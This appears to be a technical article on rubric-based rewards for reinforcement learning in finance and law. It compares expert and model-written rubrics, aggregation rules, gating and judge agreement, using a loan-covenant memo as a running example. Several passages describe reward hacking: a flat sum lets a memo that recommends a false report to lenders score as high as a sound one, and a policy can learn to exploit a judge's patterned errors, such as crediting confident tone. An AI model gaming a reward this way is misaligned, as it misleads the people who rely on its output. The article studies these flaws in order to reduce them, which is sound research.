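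*LP-Eval* also offers limited evidence for breaking a judgement into steps. A language model that followed the whole rubric agreed with the two experts at 0.91 and 0.93. When it skipped the intermediate steps and gave only an overall grade, agreement fell to 0.85.

Neither study had two lawyers write separate rubrics for the same question, the task that would give them the most freedom to differ. The New Hampshire rubric suggests how much they might differ. The question asks for the best defence strategy before trial, yet the rubric classes it as critically detrimental to mention pretrial motions or defences such as suppression of evidence or the right to a speedy trial. Its author may have wanted to discourage a generic list that distracts from the constitutional argument. But the same rubric gives 6 points for noting that the search was potentially illegal. Many defence lawyers would go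 straight from there to suppression, so a policy trained on this rubric would learn one lawyer's strategy.

The rubric also gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a case that the question does not mention. OpenAI called some coding tasks broken partly because their unit tests required a function name that was missing from the instructions. Requiring the citation is easier to defend, because finding the leading case is part of a lawyer's job, while nobody can deduce what name another programmer chose. Still, an answer that made the same constitutional argument from another valid precedent would lose those points.

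### Rubrics by experts and by models

Expert rubrics are expensive, so it is useful to know how much worse a policy becomes if a language model writes the criteria instead. Gunjal and colleagues tested this in medicine by training the same small model under several kinds of reward. They trained it on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for which physicians had already written rubrics, then scored the resulting models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

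| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade, so the table compares sources of criteria but does not show how well adding up separate verdicts would work.

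The 1.1-point gap between the last two rows is too small to show that models write better rubrics than physicians. In a separate comparison, rubrics written without references by o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%, and those by GPT-4o to 34.2%, close to the physicians' result. The physicians' rubrics did not win easily, even though the test used physicians' rubrics from the same benchmark. This is fairly good evidence that model-written criteria can work about as well when the model has a good answer to copy from.

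That condition matters in finance and law. Adding a reference answer improved results with the plain 1-to-10 grade by almost 8 points, about as much as using a rubric written without one. To write C5, a model has to know that this agreement excludes synergies, and it would learn this from a specialist's memo. The method changes what the expert produces and may save time, but an expert still has to write that memo or check one that a model has written. Gunjal and colleagues did not test finance or law, where two good reference memos could also lead to different rubrics.

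Models are weakest at predicting mistakes. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues found that policies scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included pitfall criteria written by a model. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires someone who knows which errors are common and serious. The pitfall criterion in the loan rubric is C5.

*RubricBench* finds a much larger advantage for human-written rubrics than Gunjal and colleagues do. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or sounds more confident. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time, and human rubrics raised their accuracy by about 27 points. The two results differ partly because of method. The judges in *RubricBench* wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, and the benchmark measures choices between two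 finished answers, not the quality of a trained policy. It also selects pairs likely to mislead a judge without good criteria, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

Model-written criteria also tend to be easier to satisfy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, the average score across 22 models was 17.9 points higher under AI-generated rubrics than under human-curated ones, and the best model reached 95.2%. The ranking hardly changed, with 18 of the 22 models moving at most one place. That is reassuring for ranking models, but scores bunched near the top would give GRPO little training signal.

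Mehta and colleagues argue that expert rubrics are worth their price because experts capture intentions that models miss. They trained models successfully on expert rubrics but did no matching run with model-written rubrics for the same prompts, so they cannot attribute the gains to the experts.

### Generating rubrics at scale

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several models each drafted criteria while referring to an example answer, because criteria written from the prompt alone tend to be generic or invented. A model then merged the drafts, removing repetition and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model studied two of the best answers and added criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. For the loan memo, the early drafts might contain C1 and C2, and the last step might add a criterion for explaining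 how the agreement defines EBITDA.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions. A policy trained on the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 for one trained on the originals. Part of the gain may come from using better models to write the rubrics, since the new ones were written with models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and the originals with GPT-4o. The prompts cover science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction following, but not finance or law.

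*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one and asks it for criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are broader principles, such as sound reasoning. The model then uses the rubric to judge the same pair, and the method discards the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer.

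The filter can only be as good as the preferences it uses. For their medical and science data, Liu and colleagues used existing reward models to decide which answers were better, so a rubric passed the filter only if it reproduced a reward model's ranking. If such a model rated the polished memo that reports 3.36 as better, a rubric containing C5 would probably fail.

Tkachenko and colleagues, who work at Handshake AI, avoid preference labels by assuming that a stronger model usually writes better answers than a weaker one. Their system drafts five rubrics and measures how often each model's answers meet each criterion. The difference, which they call the strong–weak edge, is

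e(c) = (stronger model's pass rate on criterion c) − (weaker model's pass rate on c).

The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge and fills its gaps. It does this partly by writing deliberately bad answers, asking a reviewing model what is wrong with them, and turning the defects into new criteria. It then deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. On average across benchmarks that included PRBench, the finished rubrics agreed with human assessments 9% more closely than those from the best other automatic method. Tkachenko and colleagues still call expert-written rubrics the gold standard.

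The deletion rule could remove the criterion that a lender cares about most. Suppose the rubric words C5 positively, as "The memo excludes the synergies from EBITDA." Companies often add synergies back, and the stronger model does the same in three of its five memos, so only two pass. None of the weaker model's three memos mentions the adjustment, so all three pass. The edge is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the rule deletes the criterion. A specialist would have kept it, because it catches an error that capable models make.

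In *Open Rubric System* (2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba reject fixed rubrics for open-ended tasks. Instead, a judge writes new criteria for each pair of answers based on how the two differ, following a general guideline that experts can edit. If two loan memos both reported the breach correctly, the criteria would focus on their advice. The researchers accept that fixed rubrics work where a good answer is well defined and experts have set standards, such as in high-stakes professional work. That exception fits C1 to C3 better than C4.

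In legal tasks, the facts may be spread across a folder of documents, a difficulty that medical questions mostly lack. Harvey LAB is a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks, each with such a folder and a rubric written by hand. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) has models infer criteria from the instructions and the documents, then select a usable set from a larger pool. It finds that the main weakness is in selection. For example, a long loan agreement would yield dozens of accurate criteria about notice addresses, governing law and interest dates, but the model would have to recognise that the cure period and the ban on synergies matter more to this finance director.

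## From verdicts to a reward and a policy update

The judge gives each loan memo five verdicts, one for each criterion, but GRPO needs a single number. The aggregation rule, which combines the verdicts into that number, determines how much good material can make up for a serious error. The choice of rule matters even when every verdict is correct, so we can assume for now that they all are.

Four memos answer the finance director's question about the covenant. Memo A gives the correct ratio and concludes that the company is in breach, but includes nothing else. Memo B counts the synergies, gets 3.36, and finds no breach, but it still names the cure period and suggests asking for a waiver as a precaution. Memo C is correct until its last paragraph, which adds the synergies back and tells the finance director to report 3.36 to the lenders. Memo D offers general remarks about covenants.

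| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: states that leverage is 3.65 | +10 | yes | no | yes | no |
| C2: concludes that the company is in breach | +8 | yes | no | yes | no |
| C3: states the cure period | +5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| C4: advises seeking a waiver | +3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| C5: treats the synergies as allowed | −8 | no | yes | yes | no |

Most lenders would probably rank A first. It is incomplete, but nothing in it would get the company into trouble. C shows more knowledge but ends by recommending a false report.

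### Weighted sums

The simplest rule adds the weights of all the criteria found in the memo, including the negative ones, and divides by the largest total a memo could earn. Let vᵢ be 1 if the memo contains what criterion i describes and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight. Then

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (sum of the positive weights).

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this flat aggregation. The positive weights in the loan rubric add up to 26. Memo A, the sound one, earns 18 points and scores 18/26 = 0.69. Memo B earns 8 points for C3 and C4, loses 8 for C5, and scores 0. Memo C, which recommends a false report, earns all 26 points, loses 8, and ties with memo A at 0.69. Memo D scores 0.

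A second version gives credit for errors that the memo avoids. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

R = [Σ₊ wᵢvᵢ + Σ₋ |wᵢ|(1 − vᵢ)] / Σ|wᵢ|,

where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and the denominator over all of them. The result always lies between 0 and 1, whereas flat aggregation can go below zero. The absolute weights in the loan rubric add up to 34, and the scores are 0.76 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.24 for D. D collects 8 points for not making a mistake about synergies that it never discusses.

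For a single prompt, the difference between the two formulas is only a change of scale. Every score under the second formula equals (26 × the flat score + 8) / 34, so the order of the memos and the relative distances between them stay the same. The difference matters more when someone averages scores over many prompts. *PRBench* reports a variant of its scores that adjusts for the lowest total each rubric allows. Without this adjustment, a rubric writer who added penalties or reworded a requirement as a penalty would lower the average even if the answers stayed the same.

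In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, an answer also earns credit for avoiding errors. The judge checks each criterion separately, and the software converts the rubric's labels into fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. Pitfall criteria are meant to be worded as something the answer avoids. If C1 and C2 are essential, C3 is important, C4 is optional and C5 is a pitfall, the weights total 3.9. Memo A scores 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 and memo C, the dangerous one, scores higher at 3.0/3.9 = 0.77.

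Raising the penalty for C5 to −10, the largest PRBench allows, would lower C's score to 0.62 under flat aggregation, below A but still far above the useless memo D. Lowering C's score to D's level would take a penalty of −26, because C earns every positive point in the rubric. Longer rubrics make this problem worse because they contain more positive points that can offset an error.

### One overall grade

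Developers can avoid choosing a formula by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the labelled criteria, considers them "holistically", and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. A judge that understands lending might see that C's last paragraph spoils the memo and give it a 3. But nobody can look up how much weight C5 received, and the judge may weigh it differently in the next memo. If a prompt has sixteen answers, some must also tie, because there are only ten possible grades.

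Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model under both rules and report that implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, while fixed weighted sums offered more control but could be "brittle". They recommend neither for every purpose, because explicit weights are hard to tune but easier to interpret. The comparison covers medicine and science, and it can't show that the weighted sum itself caused the weaker results, because the two rules also differ in whether the judge sees the criteria together or one at a time.

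Another of their experiments suggests that importance labels matter less than expected. Policies trained with rubrics without labels scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, compared with 37.2% with labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so extra criteria seem to have helped more than labeling their importance. But these are small differences from single-domain experiments, and the loan example shows that a weight can decide whether a false report ties with a correct one.

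### Requiring every criterion

An all-required rule gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets every desired criterion and contains none of the listed errors, and 0 otherwise. It is the rubric version of the all-pass reward for code. All four loan memos score 0. For example, A omits the cure period and the waiver, and C counts the synergies.

This strictness can improve results. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions under three rewards. The untrained model scored 51.4. Rewarding the share of criteria met raised the score to 53.6, the all-required rule raised it to 58.1, and an equal mixture of the two raised it to 55.7. But the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the all-required reward measured the same thing as the test.

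The all-required rule also suits the tasks. In one example, a user wants a list of hikes with the trail names in bold, italic and underlined. The answer uses only bold but meets the other six of the seven criteria, so it would earn 6/7 under the fractional reward and nothing under the all-required rule. That is strict but defensible, since the user asked for the format. In the loan rubric, C4 is the debatable criterion, because under the all-required rule even an excellent memo would earn nothing if it recommended new equity instead of a waiver.

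### Gates for critical errors

A gate, or veto, keeps partial credit for ordinary criteria and sets the reward to zero if the answer commits a critical error. For the loan rubric, the formula is

R = (positive points earned / 26) × g,

where g is 0 if the memo treats the synergies as allowed and 1 if it does not. A keeps its 0.69. B and C fall to 0, where they join D.

Several methods published in 2026 use a version of this. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the verdict on each of a set of hard constraints, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, gives partial credit for positive criteria and treats a confirmed pitfall as a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the gate to omissions, giving zero reward if the answer fails any essential criterion or meets two or more of them only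 partly. The paper's reason is that a plain weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", which is how points for the cure period and the waiver offset C's error.

A gate also discards information. C contains a correct calculation and D contains nothing, yet both score 0. If most memos in a group made the synergies error, the policy would learn little from their other differences.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes something less drastic, with medical examples. It groups related criteria, and the judge returns one verdict per group. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids the fault named in a "failure clause". The reward is the sum over the groups. In the loan rubric, C1 and C2 could form a diagnosis group, with a failure clause against counting the synergies, and C3 and C4 could form a next-steps group. If each group carried the combined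 weight of its criteria, A would score 18/26. C would lose the points for the diagnosis but keep 8/26 for the next steps. This ranks A above C and C above D, as most lenders would. But B would also get 8/26, even though it recommends next steps for a breach that it says does not exist.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Credit for avoided errors | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
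| All criteria required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on C5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups with a failure clause | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

### How the policy learns from the scores

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

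Under flat aggregation, the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards are both 0.346. The advantages are +1 for A, −1 for B, +1 for C and −1 for D. Crediting avoided errors gives the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the change of scale. With the gate, A's advantage rises to about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Under the all-required rule, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and in practice the software sets the advantages to zero.

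The training algorithm next adjusts the probability of every token, or piece of a word, in each answer. It maximises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β × (distance from the reference policy).

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the advantage of the answer containing the token. A positive advantage favours raising ρ, and a negative one favours lowering it. The clip function removes any further gain from moving ρ past set limits in a single update. In an experiment at Vanguard, an investment company, the limits were 0.8 and 1.28. For a token with an old probability of 0.10, this meant no further gain from raising the probability above 0.128 if the advantage was positive, or from lowering it below 0.08 if the advantage was negative. The last term, weighted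 by β, discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting model.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage. Training with flat aggregation therefore makes all of memo C more likely, including the paragraph that recommends the false report, while training with the gate makes all of it less likely, including the correct calculation. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes this as an ambiguity in rubric rewards and tries to assign reward to individual tokens. With one reward for the whole memo, training needs many memos to separate the effect of the correct calculation on reward from that of the bad advice.

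Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how large a difference in reward is. Suppose three memos score 0 and the fourth scores 3/26 because it suggests a waiver and does nothing else. Its advantage is +1.73, the same as A received with the gate for getting the ratio and the breach right. *GDPO* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a pair of answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with rewards of 0 and 2. It proposes standardising each component of the reward separately before adding them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, shows mathematically that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish answers with equal weighted sums, and that separate standardisation generally can.

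Standardising would not help with these four memos, though. Exactly two of them satisfy each criterion, so it scales all five criteria by the same factor and leaves A and C tied. To separate them reliably, someone has to decide that counting the synergies deserves a deduction of more than 8 points.

### When a whole group teaches nothing

Groups without any spread in their rewards waste the cost of generating and grading them. For a reward of 0 or 1, the chance of such a group is easy to work out. Suppose the policy succeeds on a given prompt with probability p and writes G independent answers. All G succeed with probability p × p × … × p = p^G. All G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Since both cannot happen together, the chance of a group without signal is

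p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.1 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so 43% of the groups for such a prompt are wasted. Doubling the group to sixteen answers cuts this to 19% but takes twice the compute. Easy prompts have the same problem, since p = 0.9 with eight answers also gives 0.43. Foody's rule of thumb is that the policy should succeed once or twice in sixteen attempts. In groups of sixteen, a policy that succeeds once on average gets no signal from 36% of groups, and one that succeeds twice gets none from 12%.

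Partial credit, whether from a rubric or from a pass-rate reward for code, reduces this waste. But having more possible scores helps only if better answers usually score higher.

### Vanguard's search experiment

In October 2026, researchers at Vanguard tested this distinction in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They want software agents that can search a financial company's documents. Clients rarely use the same words as those documents, so an agent first rewrites the client's question as a search query. The researchers trained only this rewriting step, using a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and kept the search engine and the model that wrote the final answer fixed.

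The expert work was modest. An annotator saw about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites, chosen to include successes, failures and rewrites that merely copied the question. For each pair, the annotator marked from 0 to 2 how well the retrieved passages answered the question, then marked four qualities that explained the result. These became the rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps what the user wants to know | 0.35 |
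| Keeps the important names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
| Adds specific terms that narrow the search | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

During training, a judge gave each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion. The rubric score R_SME ("SME" stands for subject-matter expert) is the weighted sum of those marks, each divided by 2. The reward mixes it with a score for the search results:

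R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × R_SME,

with a set to 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55. A program computes R_retrieval from the rank of the passages that contain the known answer. It then multiplies the result by two soft gates, which reduce the score of a rewrite that drops the question's key words or is badly formed, but never to zero.

Suppose two rewrites both fail to find the answer, so R_retrieval is 0. One keeps only some of the important names but is otherwise faultless, so its rubric score is 0.875. The other gets 1 on every criterion and has a rubric score of 0.5. With a = 0.70, their rewards are 0.26 and 0.15. A reward based only on whether the search succeeded would be 0 for both.

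The researchers checked the judge against the expert's marks before training. The check was not fully independent, because the judge's prompt included marks from the same set of 100 as examples. The paper gives no figure for how closely the judge and the expert agreed.

Before training, they also measured how often the eight rewrites of a question received different rewards. They then trained the model with each reward and tested it on about 9,000 questions. Recall@3 is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top three passages contains the answer.

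| Method | Groups with any spread in reward | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | n/a | 71.91 |
| Prompted model, no training | n/a | 67.90 |
| Reward of 1 for a successful search, otherwise 0 | 6.5% | 67.96 |
| Reward based on bands of retrieval success | 17.5% | 68.54 |
| Graded retrieval score only | 41.4% | 71.94 |
| Graded retrieval score plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.62–74.00 |

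The paper's headline gain of up to 6% in Recall@3 is the 6-point gap between the best rubric run (74.00) and the model trained on the 0-or-1 reward (67.96). This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the 0-or-1 model did worse than searching with the original question. Compared with no rewriting, the best rubric run gained 2.1 points. The training set-up also differed, because the software replaced groups whose rewards were all the same when it used the graded rewards, but not when it used the 0-or-1 reward. The researchers left replacement off there because it would have hidden the problem they wanted to show.

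The last two rows are the more informative comparison. The graded retrieval score raised the share of useful groups from 6.5% to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it by only about 3 points more. Yet recall improved over the original questions only after the team added the rubric. So the extra spread kept training going, and the rubric seems to have improved its direction.

Training with the rubric also raised the final answers' average score from two judges that had not seen the rubric, from 0.743 to 0.755. It also made the policy less dependent on the number of search results. Policies transferred from the top ten results in training to the top three in testing lost at most 0.42 points of recall with the rubric, but 2.96 without it. All these improvements are small, and the transfer results come from one run per setting.

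Most of the wasted groups were not the hard cases that motivate the paper. In about 18% of groups, all eight rewrites failed. If that figure and the 6.5% come from the same sample, all eight succeeded in roughly 75% of groups. Using an average success rate for every question in the simple formula would badly underestimate this waste. At an 80% success rate, only 17% of groups of eight would lack a signal, compared with the 93.5% the researchers measured. Success rates vary between questions, and on most of them this rewriter nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

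The paper is only indirectly relevant to finance. Its model was trained on Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. The paper describes its method as needing no reference answer for each question, but its retrieval score counts passages that contain a reference answer. A company would need such answers for its own documents, or another way to tell whether a search had worked. Scoring search queries with a rubric also doesn't involve disagreements over whether a lender should grant a waiver.

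### Credit without a foundation

Memo B earned 8 points for naming the cure period and recommending a waiver, even though its conclusion was that the company was not in breach. Each verdict is correct because the memo contains both statements. But advice about curing a breach has little value when the memo's conclusion is that no breach occurred. Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation, meaning that a criterion adds to or subtracts from the reward even though the condition that gives it meaning is missing.

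Penalties can go wrong in the same way. A rubric might deduct points from a memo that doesn't say how much new equity the owners must contribute. That deduction makes sense only if the memo recommends new equity, but a flat sum could also apply it to a memo that recommends a waiver.

Their remedy, GEAR, adds a map of dependencies to the rubric. Before training, a language model reads the question and the criteria and marks which criteria depend on which. It is not given any answers, so the map is the same for every rollout. When an answer fails a criterion, any criterion that depends on it keeps 60% of its credit if the dependency is weak and 20% if it is strong. If the dependency is of the third type, activation, the dependent criterion keeps no credit because it does not apply.

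The judge may return a probability instead of a plain yes or no. If pᵢ is its score for criterion i, GEAR calculates an adjusted score

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ],

where the product runs over the criteria j that i depends on, and λⱼᵢ is 0.6, 0.2 or 0. If the foundation is certainly present, qⱼ is 1 and the bracket equals 1, so nothing changes. If it is certainly absent, the bracket equals λⱼᵢ. GEAR then puts the adjusted scores into the flat weighted sum.

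In the loan rubric, C4 might depend strongly on C2, and C3 only weakly, because the cure period is useful to know on its own. B's credit then falls from 5 points to 3 for C3 and from 3 points to 0.6 for C4. After the deduction for C5, B's total is −4.4 and its reward is −0.17. B previously tied with D but now ranks below it, with an advantage of about −1.20 against −0.77. A and C remain tied at a reward of 0.69, because C states the foundation for each of its points. This rubric would still need a gate, because GEAR deals with missing foundations, while C's fault is an error that its other merits outweigh.

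Lv and colleagues tested GEAR in medicine, general writing and law. For law, they took 200 training problems and 50 validation problems from PLawBench, a set of case-analysis problems with scoring rubrics. They told the model that drew the maps that a summary of the facts often supports the legal reasoning, that statutes also support the reasoning, and that the reasoning supports the conclusion. They also told it not to draw dependencies in the opposite direction. The legal rubrics averaged four criteria and about two dependencies.

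| Model trained | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

These are average legal scores over three training runs. Hard gating uses the same map but removes all credit from a criterion whose foundation is missing. Lv and colleagues attribute its poor results to mistakes by the judge, since one wrong verdict on a foundation removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. The result is only weak evidence against the gate on C5, which guards against one critical error and does not affect the other criteria.

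A gain of about 7 points is large for a change to the arithmetic, especially since GEAR is identical to the flat sum for the nearly 30% of legal rubrics that had no dependencies. But fifty validation cases are few, and repeating the training does not show whether another fifty would give the same result. The advantage remained when Gemini graded the answers using PLawBench's own instructions, with averages for the two models of 68.1 with the flat sum and 74.4 with GEAR. Randomly rearranging the dependencies in the maps, while keeping their number the same, brought no improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from reducing some criteria's credit.

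GEAR also takes away credit that an answer deserves. In human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit for criteria whose foundations were present, while hard gating kept 23%. GEAR can lose deserved credit because when the judge's confidence in a foundation is only fairly high, the score of everything built on it drops.

Rubric authors can get part of the benefit without a map by writing the condition into the criterion. C4 could become "The memo concludes that the company is in breach and advises it to seek a waiver." Rewording criteria this way raised the average score across the three subjects and both models from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR with the original wording reached 73.3. Rewording may be easier for a bank whose experts already edit its rubrics, although the new criterion is no longer atomic.

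Human annotators judged 91.7% of a sample of GEAR's dependencies to be valid, but they did not look for dependencies it had missed. GEAR also cannot represent alternatives. A rubric for the loan memo might reasonably accept either a waiver or new equity and give no extra credit for recommending both. GEAR can represent that each recommendation depends on finding a breach, but not that either one is enough.

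## How accurately the judge grades, and how training exploits its errors

The scores for the four loan memos were calculated as if every verdict were correct, but the judge is a language model and makes mistakes. Scattered mistakes mostly slow training down, but mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them.

### One grading call

Mahmoud and colleagues gave all the judges in their study of medical and scientific answers the same instructions. The judge receives the prompt, the policy's answer and the full numbered list of criteria. For each criterion, it returns a short explanation and then true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, unless the criterion lists them as examples. If a criterion describes a fault, the judge reports whether the fault is present. A program then applies the weights.

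Memo C ends by adding the synergies back, so a correct reply on criterion C5 would explain that the last paragraph counts the $10 million as earnings, and return "true". That verdict subtracts 8 points from the memo's score. With sixteen memos per prompt and five criteria per memo, the judge has to return eighty verdicts for each prompt, and usually no person reads them.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, has the judge check each criterion separately. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, puts about a hundred criteria into a single prompt. The choice may not matter much for short rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria one at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

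An example from *LexRubric* shows how strict a judge has to be. A car secures three debts. A repairer is keeping it until the owner pays the bill, one creditor has a registered mortgage on it, and another holds it as a pledge. A model earned 26 points for ranking the three claims correctly and explaining why. It earned nothing on three other criteria, which required the relevant Civil Code article numbers, because it stated legal rules without citing the articles. A more lenient judge could easily have accepted those rules without the citations and marked the criteria as met.

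### Measuring agreement with an expert

Two graders who guess will often agree by luck, so the plain percentage of matching verdicts overstates how well a judge is doing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, uses the standard formula to check the reviewers of its own judge:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says yes.

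A kappa of 0.60 can mean that a lending specialist and a judge disagree on one criterion in five. Suppose each grades the same 100 criteria. Both mark 45 as met and 35 as unmet, the specialist alone marks 10 as met, and the judge alone marks another 10 as met. They agree on 80 of the 100, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each marks 55% as met, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and κ = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.60.

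Kappa also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If each grader said yes to 90 of the 100 criteria and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be slightly negative.

In *PRBench*, two experts and several candidate judges marked which criteria the answers to 101 finance and law tasks satisfied. The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa and averaged over the two experts, was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.589. Scale AI chose o4-mini as its judge because it cost less to run.

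*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of arguments from US court decisions, uses Landis and Koch's scale, on which agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *LAMUS* also gives 0.70 as a commonly accepted minimum for legal annotation. Neither the judges nor the experts in PRBench reach that minimum.

The result means that replacing an expert with o4-mini would change the verdicts about as much as replacing one expert with another, which is useful to a developer who would otherwise have to pay the expert. But the judge can still be wrong, and two graders with the same kappa can make very different errors. For example, one lending specialist may be slightly stricter than another about what counts as advising a waiver, with no consistent effect on which memo wins. A judge could disagree with the specialist just as often because it credits any memo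 that sounds confident.

The answers in this test also came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had been trained against these judges. During training, the policy shifts its answers toward whatever earns credit, so the judge soon grades memos unlike those in the test.

### Newer results from finance and law

Three studies from 2026 give comparable figures. Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts and three models mark 4,052 criterion-report pairs. Chen and colleagues had three legal experts grade six models' answers to 50 questions from *LexRubric*. *FinTrace* compared a judge with human raters on 90 runs by financial software agents.

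| Source | Material graded | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Criteria in finance and law | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Luan and colleagues | Criteria for financial reports | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Chen and colleagues | Criteria for Chinese legal questions | 0.59 | n/a |
| *FinTrace* | Quality of an agent's final answer | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, or slightly better. The judge looks better in *FinTrace* than in the other studies because *FinTrace* compares it with the raters' consensus, which is steadier than any one rater's marks, and uses a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. *ICBCBench* (2026) found much the same for financial reports with a different measure. Its judges and experts preferred the same report in 72.9% of pairs, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each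 other.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks done on a computer, reports less encouraging results. Giving the judge a rubric raised its correlation with expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627, but human graders who used the rubric had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert. Expert agreement is harder for a judge to match when the experts have learned to apply the same rubric in the same way, because they then agree more closely with each other.

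LLM judges often agree with one another more than with people. In *FinProBench* (2026), which derives rubrics from real financial documents, four judges reached a kappa of 0.76 on single criteria. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models grading Thai bar examination essays agreed with one another about one and a half times as well as three human examiners did. The sample was only 15 answers, however, and the examiners were nearly as consistent as the models once three answers were excluded, which turned on points that the regulation left open. If such judges supplied the reward, the policy would learn their shared view on points where qualified examiners differ.

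Luan and colleagues tried using agreement among models as a filter. When their three models were unanimous, the three analysts were also unanimous 83% of the time, and where both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict in 98.7% of cases. But a developer who used the filter for training would discard most of the rubric, because only 25.5% of 14,450 model-written criteria got unanimous verdicts on all ten reports for their question. A low share is to be expected even though the models usually agreed. They were unanimous on about 85% of single verdicts in the sample, and a criterion with that rate would pass ten independent checks only 19% of the time.

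Model rankings are much more stable than single verdicts. In *LexRubric*, the main judge disagreed with experts on about a fifth of criteria, yet three other judges ordered at least 98.7% of model pairs the same way it did. Scattered errors cancel out over 649 questions. Far fewer cancel when GRPO compares a handful of answers to one question using one rubric, so a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may still give poor rewards.

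### Whether the judge repeats itself

Luan and colleagues also ran the same judge three times on the same reports. In 9% of cases, the three verdicts were not all the same. The rate was 10% for criteria about insight and 7% for criteria about following instructions, a smaller gap than one might expect given that insight is more a matter of judgement.

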